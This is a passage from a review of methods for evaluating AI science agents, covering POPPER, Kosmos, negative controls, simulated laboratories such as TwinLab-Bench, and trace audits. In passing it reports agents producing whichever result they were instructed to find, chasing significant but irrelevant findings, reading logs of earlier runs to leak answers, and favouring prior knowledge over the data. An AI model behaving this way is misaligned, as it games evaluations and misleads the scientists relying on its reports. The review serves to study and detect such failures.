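Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on hypotheses from published research in six fields and on hypotheses about which genes regulate two immune proteins. They took the true gene hypotheses from a laboratory screen that altered genes across the whole genome. They made false ones by shuffling the columns of the datasets, which destroys any real relationship. For the main results, they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and set a target of at most 10% false positives.

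| Hypotheses | False ones accepted | True ones accepted (power) | False ones accepted with no relevance checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research in six fields | 10.3% | 63.8% | 13.4% |
| Genes regulating interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% | 34.0% |
| Genes regulating interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% | 30.0% |

POPPER's error rates were close to the target, and the relevance checker was essential for the gene hypotheses. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, accepted 17% to 31% of the false hypotheses. When POPPER used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, it accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. The e-value formula therefore can't compensate for an agent that chooses irrelevant tests or miscalculates p-values.

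Shuffled data are an easier test than real data, though. Shuffling removes any relationship between interleukin-2 and a gene that does not regulate it. In real tissue, that gene may be active alongside interleukin-2 because both are active in immune cells. POPPER could count that as support for a false hypothesis, so its error rate on false hypotheses is probably higher with real data than with shuffled data.

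Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians also worked on a sample of the interleukin-2 hypotheses. POPPER was 9.7 times faster, and its error rate and power did not differ significantly from theirs. But each person completed only two tasks, too few to show that POPPER and the experts were equally good.

Huang and colleagues examined 128 failed runs and found that the most common fault, in 36% of them, was misinterpreting a p-value. In one run, the agent meant to test whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. It instead tested whether they affect RAB39A's own activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and treated the very small p-value as evidence about interleukin-2. Only one failure involved invented data, and none showed signs that the agent had deliberately searched for significant results.

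An "unvalidated" verdict from POPPER is also weak evidence that a hypothesis is false, since POPPER failed to validate about four in ten true hypotheses. It works by trying to reject the null hypothesis and has no procedure for showing that the scientist's own hypothesis is wrong.

### Testing 400 hypotheses at once

Huang and colleagues warn that limiting the chance of a false positive for each hypothesis does not ensure that most accepted hypotheses are true. If POPPER were given only false hypotheses, it would still accept up to 10% of them, and every accepted hypothesis would be false.

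Suppose POPPER accepts 60% of true drug-disease pairs and 10% of false ones. It would accept 12 of the 20 true pairs among the 400, along with 38 false ones. Only 24% of the 50 accepted pairs would be true, so it would be wrong to call them "validated". The results would still be useful for choosing which pairs to test, because 40 pairs drawn from the accepted ones would include nearly ten true ones, compared with two in a random draw from all 400.

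Two corrections are standard. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of hypotheses. With 400 pairs and a 10% limit on the chance of any false positive, each pair would need an e-value of at least 4,000. A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false hypotheses among those accepted. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) describes a procedure for this, e-BH. The evaluator sorts the K e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(αk), where α is the permitted false discovery rate. The evaluator then accepts the top k hypotheses. Accepting ten of the 400 pairs at a rate of 10% would require the tenth-largest e-value to be at least 400/(0.1 × 10) = 400.

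The e-BH procedure stays valid however the e-values depend on one another. This matters for the drug search because the same patient records would supply evidence on many pairs. Huang and colleagues suggest using e-BH with POPPER but did not test the combination.

### Kosmos and the 102 statements

Whereas POPPER starts with a hypothesis and looks for data, Kosmos, an agent from Edison Scientific, starts with a dataset and a broad research question and produces hypotheses as it analyses the data. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the agent works for up to 12 hours in cycles of up to ten tasks, each a data analysis or a literature search. After each cycle, it updates a shared store of findings, which its developers call a world model, and uses this to choose the next tasks. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Every statement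 in its reports links to the code or paper behind it, which makes it easier to check the execution trace, the full record of the agent's steps.

To measure Kosmos's accuracy, its developers asked scientists to mark each of 102 statements from three Kosmos reports as supported or refuted. The scientists could not see Kosmos's code or the papers it had cited. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate, but accuracy varied by type of statement.

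| Type of statement | Judged accurate | What the scientists checked |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% (47 of 55) | Whether their own analysis of the same dataset agreed |
| Literature | 82.1% (23 of 28) | Whether published papers supported it |
| Interpretation | 57.9% (11 of 19) | Whether it followed reasonably from the report |

The counts in the table are the ones that fit the published percentages. With only 19 interpretations, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The standard was also fairly lenient, because the scientists assumed the results behind each interpretation were correct and judged only the reasoning.

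Rodriques and Hinks (2025) wrote in *Kosmos*, the post announcing the system, that 79.4% of its "conclusions" are accurate, but that figure includes many routine calculations and facts from papers. Interpretations, such as claims about why something happens, are the statements most like hypotheses, and 57.9% of them were accurate. A typical Kosmos narrative contains about 25 claims, so at the overall rate about five would be wrong, and one wrong claim can be enough to invalidate the argument.

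Mitchener and colleagues attribute the low score for interpretation to the agent's tendency to confuse statistical significance with scientific value. Rodriques and Hinks add that Kosmos often pursues statistically significant but irrelevant findings, and that longer runs make this more likely. This is expected with multiple testing, since a longer run includes more tests.

One of Kosmos's discoveries shows a better use of existing data. Kosmos found that as mice age, neurons in a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early make fewer flippases, proteins that help keep a cell's outer membrane in order. The researchers then looked for the same pattern in mouse data from another group and in human brain tissue, and found it in both. They suggest that a difference in measurement method contributed to the smaller effect in the second mouse dataset, but effects that an agent selects because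 they are striking also tend to shrink when measured again.

### An independent audit

In *When AI Does Science* (November 2025), Nusrat and Nusrat audited three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. For each, they built a null model, a description of what the data would look like if the hypothesis were false. They repeated the analysis with thousands of randomly chosen genes and counted how often these did as well as the genes Kosmos had picked.

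The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps control damaged cells. Across four cell lines the correlation was −0.40, the opposite of the predicted direction, and 76% of random five-gene sets had a correlation at least that strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call this result false, but "unsupported" would be more accurate because four cell lines are too few to show whether the hypothesis is true. Four items can be ordered in only 24 ways, so even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would arise by chance 8% of the time.

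The second hypothesis named two genes, OGT and CDO1, that might predict how strongly breast cancer cells respond. A third of random genes did at least as well as OGT. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with the response across 16 cell lines, and only 0.39% of random genes matched it. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as the well-supported discovery, so their headline of one supported, one uncertain and one false result leaves out that OGT failed.

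The evidence for CDO1 is also weaker than it looks. The null model compares CDO1 with a gene picked at random, but Kosmos picked CDO1 after analysing the same dataset. If that dataset covered 20,000 genes, about 78 would match CDO1's correlation, and an agent that searched them all would be sure to find one. A fairer null model would repeat the whole search on shuffled data and record the best gene each time. Testing CDO1 on a dataset that Kosmos had never seen would be better still, but Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they did not have one.

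The third hypothesis was that the activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after treatment. In 248 patients, a higher score based on these genes was associated with 2.46 times the risk of recurrence (p = 0.007), but 37% of random 12-gene sets had an effect at least as large. Many genes reflect how fast a tumour is growing, so almost any 12 of them may carry some information about recurrence. However, only 1.7% of random sets ranked patients by risk as well as the proposed genes did. Nusrat and Nusrat therefore call the result uncertain.

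An audit of three hypotheses can't establish how often Kosmos is wrong. The audit is most useful for showing, through the prostate result, that an ordinary p-value can make a fairly common pattern look special. Comparing the result with a few thousand random gene sets revealed the problem and took very little effort.

### Making agents attack their own claims

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents should spend more of their effort looking for ways a claim could fail. Extra checks used to take a scientist days, so skipping them was somewhat excusable, but an agent can both produce an analysis and try to refute it with almost no effort. Under their "falsification-first" standard, every claim from existing data would come with a record of serious attempts to refute it, including tests of other explanations and of arbitrary choices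 in the analysis. Journals would require code that reviewers can run, and reviewers would use agents to try to refute the main claim. The claim would remain a hypothesis until an experiment confirmed it.

To show the need for this, they gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded. The first found that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood went with a score 0.045 points lower on a 27-point depression scale (p = 0.0006). The second found essentially no difference (p = 0.86).

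The two results conflict less than they appear to. The second agent's margin of error, converted to the same units, runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. Its analysis was too imprecise to detect such a small effect. This also shows a weakness in the proposal, since an agent told to break a claim can always choose a poor analysis that fails to detect the effect. A failed attempt to find an effect should count against a claim only if the analysis could have detected an effect of the claimed size.

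Fa and Culjak also explicitly instructed the agents to reach a particular answer. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* cites two studies in which hinting at a preferred direction shifted agents' estimates only modestly. But a laboratory that asks an agent to "find support" for its drug gives much the same instruction as Fa and Culjak did.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a test in which the correct result is known to be no effect. Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *OpenScientist*, used one to test their open-source agent. The agent had proposed four hypotheses about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, from data on 99 samples. The researchers then asked it to test the hypotheses on another 162 samples, and separately on a copy in which they had shuffled the patients' disease-stage labels without telling the agent.

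On the real data, OpenScientist supported three of the four hypotheses. According to the paper's results section, it supported none of those three on the shuffled copy. It also flagged the copy's signal as unusually weak. But according to the discussion section, some hypotheses "remained statistically supported" in randomised analyses, and the agent does not yet reliably reject hypotheses when there is nothing to find. The agent also did not correct for the number of tests across its repeated rounds of analysis.

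Other details support the more cautious reading. The agent found 582 genes that differed between disease stages in the shuffled data, compared with 6,653 in the real data. A sound procedure should usually find almost none in shuffled data, although one unlucky shuffle can affect several comparisons that share patients. The agent also recommended processing the shuffled data differently to "recover biological signal". Roberts and colleagues treat this as good judgement about data quality, but an agent that followed the advice would keep searching until it found a pattern in noise.

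OpenScientist's fourth hypothesis was that the most important change in gene activity comes between two early stages of the disease. It rejected this hypothesis because the change from healthy cells to the first stage was larger, in both the real and the shuffled data. The agreement between the two is a reason for doubt, though Roberts and colleagues present it as confirmation. Shuffled labels contain no information about disease, so if the same pattern appears there, something else may be producing it, such as unequal group sizes.

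An evaluator could use the same method on the drug search by shuffling which patients took which drug, running the agent on 100 shuffled copies, and counting how often it reports a benefit. If it reports one in 30 of them, a reported benefit in the real records is weak evidence that the drug works. This tests every choice the agent makes, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how many analyses it tried.

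Shuffling also removes misleading patterns in real records, such as healthier patients being more likely to receive a drug. To detect those patterns, the evaluator needs a different negative control, an outcome the drug could not plausibly affect. If patients on the drug also had fewer car accidents, they were probably more careful or healthier to begin with, which may also explain their healthier livers.

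### What existing data cannot settle

Even a perfect analysis of patient records may leave the cause of a disease unclear. Fa and Culjak point out that causal conclusions rest on assumptions about how the data arose, and that the same correlations can't be used to test those assumptions. An agent can adjust for age and weight, but not for a difference that no one recorded. Genetic data can sometimes help with this problem. People inherit gene variants more or less at random, so if those with variants that raise a protein's level have less disease, the protein may protect against it. Kosmos used this method, called Mendelian randomisation, to argue that the protein SOD2 reduces scarring in the heart. But the argument fails if the variants affect the heart other than through SOD2.

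Existing data also can't be used to test a hypothesis about conditions that nobody measured. In one study, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and concluded that cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA instead of making new ones. The dataset recorded how much of each chemical was present at one moment, but distinguishing recycling from new production would require measuring how fast the chemicals were being made. For many of the 400 pairs, the relevant patient data don't exist, because no patient with the disease has taken the drug, or none has taken it at the dose needed.

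Finally, adding more datasets does not help if they all share an error. Suppose hospitals estimate liver scarring with a blood test, and the drug lowers the substance the test measures without affecting the scars. Every hospital's records would then show a benefit. POPPER would multiply the e-values across hospitals, and the product would eventually pass any threshold, because e-values protect against chance but not against faulty measurement. The records could reveal the mistake only if some patients had also had a biopsy.

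## Testing agents in simulated laboratories

A simulated laboratory is software that accepts requests for experiments and returns results. The evaluator gives the agent a problem and a budget, then sees which experiments it chooses and whether it revises its hypothesis when a result contradicts it. Existing data can't show whether an agent knows which measurement to ask for, because they can't supply a new one on request. A hidden-outcome test shows neither the agent's choice of experiments nor its response to results, because the agent submits its predictions without getting any results back.

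The evaluator also knows the right answer, either because someone wrote the simulation's rules or because a real laboratory later found the cause. Several agents can attempt the same problem from the same starting point at little cost. However, a simulation tests the agent, not its hypotheses, because simulated liver cells respond to a drug only as the designer assumed.

### Where the readings come from

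Designers produce readings in three main ways, and each can mislead an evaluator differently.

| Design | Source of a reading | Example for a liver drug | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rules | Rules or equations that the designer wrote | A formula links the dose of an imaginary drug to collagen | The rules may be simpler than anything in nature |
| Replay | A table of recorded results | The software looks up the collagen that a laboratory measured for the chosen drug | The agent can choose only experiments that someone ran, and past errors look like facts |
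| Reconstruction | One laboratory's records, plus programs fitted to them | The software returns the recorded value, or estimates one for a dose between two recorded doses | A poor estimate looks just like a measurement |

### Worlds with invented rules

*DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) places agents in a text-based space colony where they can move around, pick up objects and use instruments. Its 120 tasks cover eight topics at three levels of difficulty, with five versions of each. In the Reactor Lab topic, the agent must start a reactor by setting the right resonance frequency. It has to work out which property of the crystals determines the frequency, measure several crystals, find the relationship and calculate the missing setting. In one version, the frequency is 96 times the density reading plus 102, so a crystal with a reading of 5 needs a frequency of 582.

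Software scores whether the agent completed the task and how many of the relevant steps it took. A language model or a person also checks whether the agent stated the correct rule, because an agent can complete the task without discovering the rule. For example, some human scientists who tried the tasks got stuck and tried the possible frequencies one by one.

Those 11 scientists, who all had a master's or doctorate in a natural science, completed an average of 66% of the tasks at the two harder levels. The best agent built on GPT-4o completed 18%. Ai2 still gave a figure of about 20% in April 2026 but did not name the systems, so that figure may be for older models.

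More recent results cover only parts of the benchmark. In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on 12 new versions of two topics at each of the harder levels. They compared a plain agent with EvoBelief, a system that records each suspected rule with its evidence and lets only tested rules guide the agent's plans. The table also gives the completion rates of the human scientists, who each played one version.

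| Topic and level | Human scientists | GPT-5.4, plain agent | GPT-5.4 with EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Lab, normal | 60% | 0% | 83% |
| Reactor Lab, challenge | 33% | 0% | 58% |
| Plant Nutrients, normal | 100% | 42% | 75% |
| Plant Nutrients, challenge | 70% | 50% | 83% |

The plain agent took about two-thirds of the relevant steps in Reactor Lab but never stated the correct rule, so it probably had more trouble working out the law than handling the instruments. EvoBelief has a component that fits laws to measurements, which Reactor Lab requires. EvoBelief's lead was smaller in Plant Nutrients, where the difference in completion between it and the best competing agent could be due to chance. The plain agent completed half of the challenge tasks in Plant Nutrients without ever stating the rule, so an evaluator who looked only at completion would have credited it with discoveries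 it had not made.

In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3-Flash on 16 easy tasks. Its success rate rose from 43.8% to 93.8% after they let the software around the model evolve. That software evolved on other versions of the same eight topics, so part of the gain may not carry over to unfamiliar topics. Neither study gives an overall score for current models on the harder levels.

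DiscoveryWorld is a simplified version of ordinary science, so background knowledge helps. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, tried to make such knowledge useless. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference, each with about five rules that do not hold on Earth. The agent, Albert, had three to six fictitious instruments per world and up to 24 hours. One component of Albert proposes several hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment. They repeat this until Albert submits a theory or runs out of time.

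With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal relationships. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal relationship but only two of the chemistry rules. With either model, it found at most three of the five rules in each of ecology, physics and genetics. Albert therefore did more than repeat laws from its models' training data, but its success in one simulated science is weak evidence that it will succeed in another.

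The scoring is generous. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times per world and kept the best run. An agent with a 40% chance of finding a particular rule in one run has a 78% chance of finding it in at least one of three. They did not subtract points for false rules, so an agent that stated three true rules and two false ones scored the same as one that stated only the three true ones. In the drug search, however, each false hypothesis could use up one of the 40 tests. Some information also leaked between runs in early trials, when agents looked for the logs of previous attempts, and Rowstron and Chadha now isolate each run.

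A newer benchmark scores predictions instead of stated rules. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Unsatz*, generated 80 hidden systems, such as two competing populations that depend on unseen resources. The agent buys experiments, writes equations that might describe the system, and receives the best-fitting coefficients from a shared program. Ji and colleagues then test its final equations under conditions outside the usual range, after interventions, and over much longer runs. In each group of tests, they divide the average prediction error by how much the measured quantity normally varies. The final error is that of the worst group:

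E = max(E₁, E₂, E₃)

For most systems, the agent succeeds if E is below 0.1. Suppose a population typically varies by 200 animals, and the agent's equations are off by 12 animals in unusual conditions, 16 after interventions and 30 in long runs. Dividing by 200 gives errors of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.15, so the agent fails, though its equations may have fitted all the data it collected.

GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven models solved between 17 and 24. The agents could not run their own code, so a full scientific agent might do better.

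Because Ji and colleagues knew the true equations, they could also find out why agents failed. They fitted the true equations, with the coefficients left unknown, to the data from each failed attempt. In 268 of 490 failures, the fitted equations passed, so the agent had collected good enough data but had not found the right structure for the equations. Agents also tended to prefer revisions that fitted their existing data more closely. In one case, DeepSeek's last revision had 76% less error on the agent's own data than its first attempt, but its predictions were badly wrong when the populations started outside the range the agent had explored.

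Success in a simulated world shows that an agent can find a rule when the world's designers have built one in, but a real problem such as liver scarring may have many interacting causes and no compact rule. Rowstron and Chadha also worry that worlds built with the help of language models might be unusually easy for those models.

### Replaying recorded experiments

A replay uses real measurements, so no one has to invent the rules. Roohani and colleagues (2025) tested BioDiscoveryAgent this way on recorded gene-perturbation screens, the type of experiment behind AssayBench. The agent tries to find the few genes that affect a cell behaviour such as growth. In each round it names a batch of genes, the software looks up the effects the laboratory measured, and the agent uses them to choose the next batch.

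BioDiscoveryAgent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was on average 21% better than Bayesian optimisation at finding relevant genes across six datasets, one of which was unpublished. Bayesian optimisation is a standard method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next tests. The agent's lead was 46% when the task excluded genes that cells need to survive.

An agent can do well in a replay without learning from the results, because it may already know which genes matter. Suppose a partner laboratory has tested 400 drugs and the agent chooses 40 of them, ten at a time. If its first ten choices contain as many effective drugs as its last ten, it may be relying on what it knew at the start. To find out, the evaluator could run the agent again and give it results from other drugs. An agent that uses the results should do worse.

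In a replay, the agent also can't try a new dose, add a control or combine two procedures unless someone has already done so. If the table has one value per drug, repeating a test returns the same number, so the agent can't find out whether a contaminated dish produced it.

### Reconstructing a real laboratory

Wan and Zhu (2026) created *TwinLab-Bench* to let agents design their own experiments while keeping the readings close to real ones. Its 52 tasks draw on sources such as open laboratory notebooks, raw instrument files and published datasets, with subjects ranging from superconductors to fish blood and 3D-printed steel. In 37 of the tasks, the agent must decide which of a laboratory's conclusions hold. In others, it must find the cause of a failure or propose a procedure that achieves a research goal.

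For each task, Wan and Zhu chose a cut-off point in the laboratory's record, either a date or a stage of the work. The tested agent receives the data, procedures and interim conclusions from before that point. The hidden answer comes from later in the record, such as a subsequent notebook entry or a published correction. In three tasks, Wan and Zhu instead combined real data with a problem and an answer documented in the literature.

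A second agent runs the simulated laboratory. The tested agent describes an experiment in ordinary language, including the materials, settings and number of repeats, and the laboratory agent searches the real laboratory's full record for it. If the real laboratory took that measurement, the laboratory agent returns the recorded value. Otherwise it runs a calculator, a fixed program that Wan and Zhu wrote from the real laboratory's data, for example by fitting a physical model to the measurements. Independent samples also receive random noise that matches the variation between real repeats.

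The laboratory agent needs the hidden answer to give readings consistent with the true cause, but it is not allowed to reveal that answer. If the tested agent asks whether a certain fault is the cause, the laboratory agent replies only that this would need an experimental test.

Every experiment uses part of a budget, which Wan and Zhu count in units such as laboratory days or wells on a plate. For most tasks, the budget is between one and three times what an expert solution needs. Some materials are irreplaceable, so an agent that uses a rare sample too early may be unable to solve the task.

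A third agent grades the final report against a list of items. Some items check whether the conclusions are correct, and others check whether the agent being tested obtained evidence for them during the run. Wan and Zhu mark a few items as core. If the report misses full credit on any core item, the whole task scores zero, so an agent can name the right cause and still fail because it did not test that cause. Otherwise, the score is the percentage of available points the report earned.

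### An oyster assay that reads too low

In one task, a laboratory has measured glycogen, a sugar that animals store for energy, in Pacific oysters. Its test produces light whose brightness indicates how much glycogen a sample contains. The agent receives the readings, sample records and draft conclusions. It must decide which conclusions hold, repair the test using what is left of the kit, and report a final value for every oyster. The readings are about 30% too low because a step that should transfer one microlitre of sample delivers only about 70% of it.

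Claude Opus 5.5 asked for the pipettes to be checked with water, and when they passed, it ruled them out as the cause of the low readings. It also remeasured the samples and blamed the calibration, which converts brightness into an amount of glycogen. It never tested the one-microlitre transfer, and it scored zero.

To distinguish a faulty transfer from a faulty calibration, the agent needed a test that would give a different result for each. Measuring the samples again would produce another low reading in either case. The agent could instead have diluted a sample tenfold and transferred ten microlitres, which should contain the same amount of glycogen as one microlitre of the original. The reading would then rise by about 43% (1/0.7 is 1.43) if the small transfer was at fault, but would not change if the calibration was.

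Opus 5.5 scored zero on 16 of the 33 tasks that required experiments. In seven of these it accepted a mechanism without testing it against an alternative, in four it chose a procedure on weak early evidence, and in one it used up a scarce material too soon. It failed the other four because it misread results or wrote a poor report.

A larger budget would not have prevented most of the failures. It does not help an agent that stops testing once it has accepted its first explanation. Across all tasks with a budget for experiments, Opus 5.5 failed 21 times and spent at least 90% of its budget in only eight of those runs. When Wan and Zhu doubled the budget for these eight, two passed.

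Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 45.0, followed by Opus 5.5 with 40.2. The other 11 models scored between 5.4 and 31.7. Under the zero rule, Fable passed some tasks and scored zero on the rest, so 45.0 does not mean it got 45% of each task right. The order of the top two is uncertain because each attempted every task only once. When Wan and Zhu ran DeepSeek-flash three times, its average ranged from 15.9 to 21.9.

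### When to trust a simulated result

The simplest check of a simulation is whether it can reproduce what is already in the record. Wan and Zhu repeated the requests in each expert solution for 12 tasks. They used the same language model to simulate the laboratory each time, but gave it different materials.

| Materials available to the model | Replies that deviated from the record | Replies that changed when the request was repeated |
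|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 41% | 31% |
| Task description and raw files | 14% | 8% |
| Full laboratory agent, with search tools and calculators | 2% | 4% |

An evaluator should therefore be wary of any simulation in which a language model makes up the readings from a description. The 2% figure covers only experiments that the real laboratory recorded, so it mostly shows that the agent can find the right number. Estimates for unrecorded experiments are harder to get right and need a different check.

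An evaluator can check a simulation's accuracy by hiding some recorded measurements, rebuilding the simulation without them, and comparing its predictions with the hidden values. Wan and Zhu did this for three tasks. The median error was 0.74% for conditions between recorded ones and 2.47% for conditions outside the recorded range. These errors are small, but the real measurements also varied very little when repeated. Including a second round, the predictions for 10 of 29 hidden readings were off by more than twice the normal variation between repeats. Three tasks are too few to show how accurate the simulations are for the other 49.

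Some assumptions can't be checked against any record, so the evaluator should change them and see whether the conclusions change. In six tasks, Wan and Zhu replaced their assumptions about unrecorded conditions with equally plausible ones, which changed between 12% and 44% of the calculators' outputs. The verdict changed in two of the twelve new runs that had a directly comparable original. In both, the agent had analysed a different set of recorded data, so the new assumptions were probably not the reason. One task, which asks why a laboratory's radiocarbon dates for bone came out too old, was more sensitive to the assumptions. Its correct answer depends on an amount of residue that the designers had to estimate.

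A zero-budget control tests whether an agent needs the experiments. Wan and Zhu copied 33 tasks and refused every request for an experiment. Neither Opus 5.5 nor DeepSeek-flash passed any of them, whereas at least one model passed 28 with the normal budget. This control is weaker than it looks, because the grading gives credit for evidence obtained during the run, which an agent without a budget can't obtain. Two other results are more convincing. Without any files or tools, Opus 5.5 worked out only two of the 52 answers. Wan and Zhu also changed the hidden cause in some tasks while leaving the agent's starting files the same, and the agent's conclusion matched the new cause in eight of ten cases.

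A low score is hard to interpret unless we know whether anyone could do better. The expert solutions average 97.8 on TwinLab-Bench, which shows that the tasks are solvable. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) includes a scripted solver for the same reason. The solver succeeds on 97.8% of the core tasks, compared with 58.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best model listed. But a solution written with knowledge of the answer doesn't show how a specialist would do in the agent's position. DiscoveryWorld's comparison with 11 scientists is more informative, and TwinLab-Bench would benefit from a similar one.

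Comparing the agent with ordinary software also helps. In a separate exercise, Rowstron and Chadha had Albert search for the best mixture of 40 ingredients and included a hand-built optimiser as a reference. Ji and colleagues ran older statistical and neural methods on 64 of their systems. Together these methods solved 14, while GPT-6 Astra solved 39, so the agent did something that standard curve-fitting could not.

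### What a simulation leaves out

A simulated experiment can fail only in ways that someone recorded or thought of. The oyster task includes a faulty transfer because the source record contains one. In real laboratories, cells also get contaminated, tubes get mislabelled and samples sit too long on the bench, often without anyone noticing. TwinLab-Bench leaves out physical handling, so it would not show whether an agent moves a microscope tip when it should not, as GPT-4o did in the AFMBench tests.

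Task selection also removes some of the difficulty of research. Wan and Zhu considered about 375 sources and kept those with a clear answer and enough raw data. In a few tasks, the right conclusion is that the question can't be answered within the budget, but even then the designers know this, whereas a laboratory with a new drug hypothesis would not.

These omissions make a poor score easier to interpret than a good one. An agent that accepts untested explanations when every pipetting step works as described will probably do so in a real laboratory too. An agent that scores well might still fail in a real laboratory, and Wan and Zhu did not compare simulated scores with performance in one.

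The most serious omission is anything nobody has observed. Suppose a drug reduces collagen at the recorded doses but kills liver cells at twice the highest recorded dose. A calculator fitted to the recorded doses would predict that the higher dose reduces collagen even more, and the agent would have good reason to recommend it.

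## Checking how the agent reached its conclusion

An agent can reach a correct answer by a method that will fail on the next question. Suppose an agent recommends a drug for liver scarring and cites its analysis of patient records, but it would have recommended the same drug whatever the records contained, because its model's training data included text about the drug. The recommendation may be right, but it is no evidence that the agent's analysis works, and the training data won't help with a drug nobody has written about.

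An evaluator can look for this kind of problem in the execution trace. The trace might show that the agent found a failed trial of the drug and left it out of its report, or accepted an explanation without testing an alternative, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in several TwinLab-Bench tasks.

### Correct answers that ignore the data

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested whether agents' correct answers came from the data they received. They used 18 questions about datasets that record gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they made one version of the dataset without the evidence for the correct answer and another in which the evidence pointed to a different answer. One question asked which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels, and they deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but chose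 it anyway, calling it "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark.

Agents built on three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When Zhang and Li reversed the evidence so that it supported a different answer, the agents followed it in 61% of runs. A stricter measure counted a correct answer only if the agent also reacted to the missing evidence and followed the reversed evidence, and accuracy fell to 41%. Claude Sonnet 5 got every question right but scored 31% on the stricter measure, while Claude Haiku 4.5 got 87% right and scored 56%.

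Prior knowledge seems to be an important cause. On ten questions about genes, replacing the gene names with meaningless codes raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. So the agents could analyse the data, but their prior knowledge often outweighed it. A biologist might also distrust a dataset that contradicts well-known biology, and the questions had no "cannot tell" option. But most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned the conflict.

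Zhang and Li also prove that an evaluator cannot tell from a single run, however detailed its trace, whether the evidence determined the agent's answer. Two agents could take identical steps on the original data and still respond differently if the data changed. A trace can reveal a fault, but the evaluator has to run the agent again on altered data to test whether its answer depends on the evidence. In the drug search, the evaluator could swap the outcomes of treated and untreated patients in a copy of the records and see whether the agent's conclusion reverses.

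### Labelling the steps in a trace

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for patterns of reasoning across many traces. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Four domains mostly involved following a known procedure: simulating molecules, modelling catalyst surfaces, training a machine-learning model and operating an atomic force microscope. Three required the agent to work out something hidden: the structure of a molecule, the ions in a solution or the wiring of a circuit. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell between these two types. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two simple kinds of agent software.

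Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in a sample of traces as hypothesis, evidence, test, judgment, update or commitment. It then linked related steps, such as a test and the hypothesis it addressed, and supported each label and link with a quotation. The researchers searched the results for patterns such as a hypothesis with no test.

In the simplified example below, an agent tries to identify a molecule from its NMR spectrum, which shows how many hydrogen atoms produce each signal.

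| What the agent did | Label | Link to other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed that the molecule is a certain isopropyl ester | Hypothesis | |
| Simulated the spectrum of that ester | Test | Tests the hypothesis |
| Received a signal from six hydrogens where the real spectrum has three | Evidence | Result of the test |
| Wrote that the molecule is not an isopropyl ester | Judgment | Contradicts the hypothesis |
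| Submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer | Commitment | No update to the hypothesis came first |

Ríos-García and colleagues call this pattern "contradiction without repair". The agent excused the mismatch by pointing out that simulations are approximate. A simulation may put a signal in slightly the wrong place, but the number of hydrogens follows from the proposed structure, so the agent should have dropped the hypothesis.

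Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces, left a hypothesis untested in 53%, and never updated a belief in 71%. They revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in only 26%, and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in 7%. The patterns were similar whether the task called for following a procedure or testing competing explanations.

This study is also the source of the figures that Bisht and colleagues cite. The model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the software around the model accounted for 1.5%. The choice of domain and breadth of the task accounted for another 30.1%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software alone cannot fix the reasoning. But they compared only two simple designs, so the 1.5% is weak evidence about agents with many components, such as Co-Scientist.

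In another experiment, the researchers gave agents the first steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps helped agents train a machine-learning model. Agents identifying molecules or ions improved only after receiving nearly the whole solution. On these two kinds of task, the chance of succeeding in every attempt fell below 5% within four to six attempts. Some decline was inevitable because the researchers had chosen tasks with mixed results, and an agent that succeeds half the time will succeed four times in a row only about 6% of the time. Still, an evaluator who saw one of the successes could easily have concluded that the agent's method was reliable.

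### Problems with the labels

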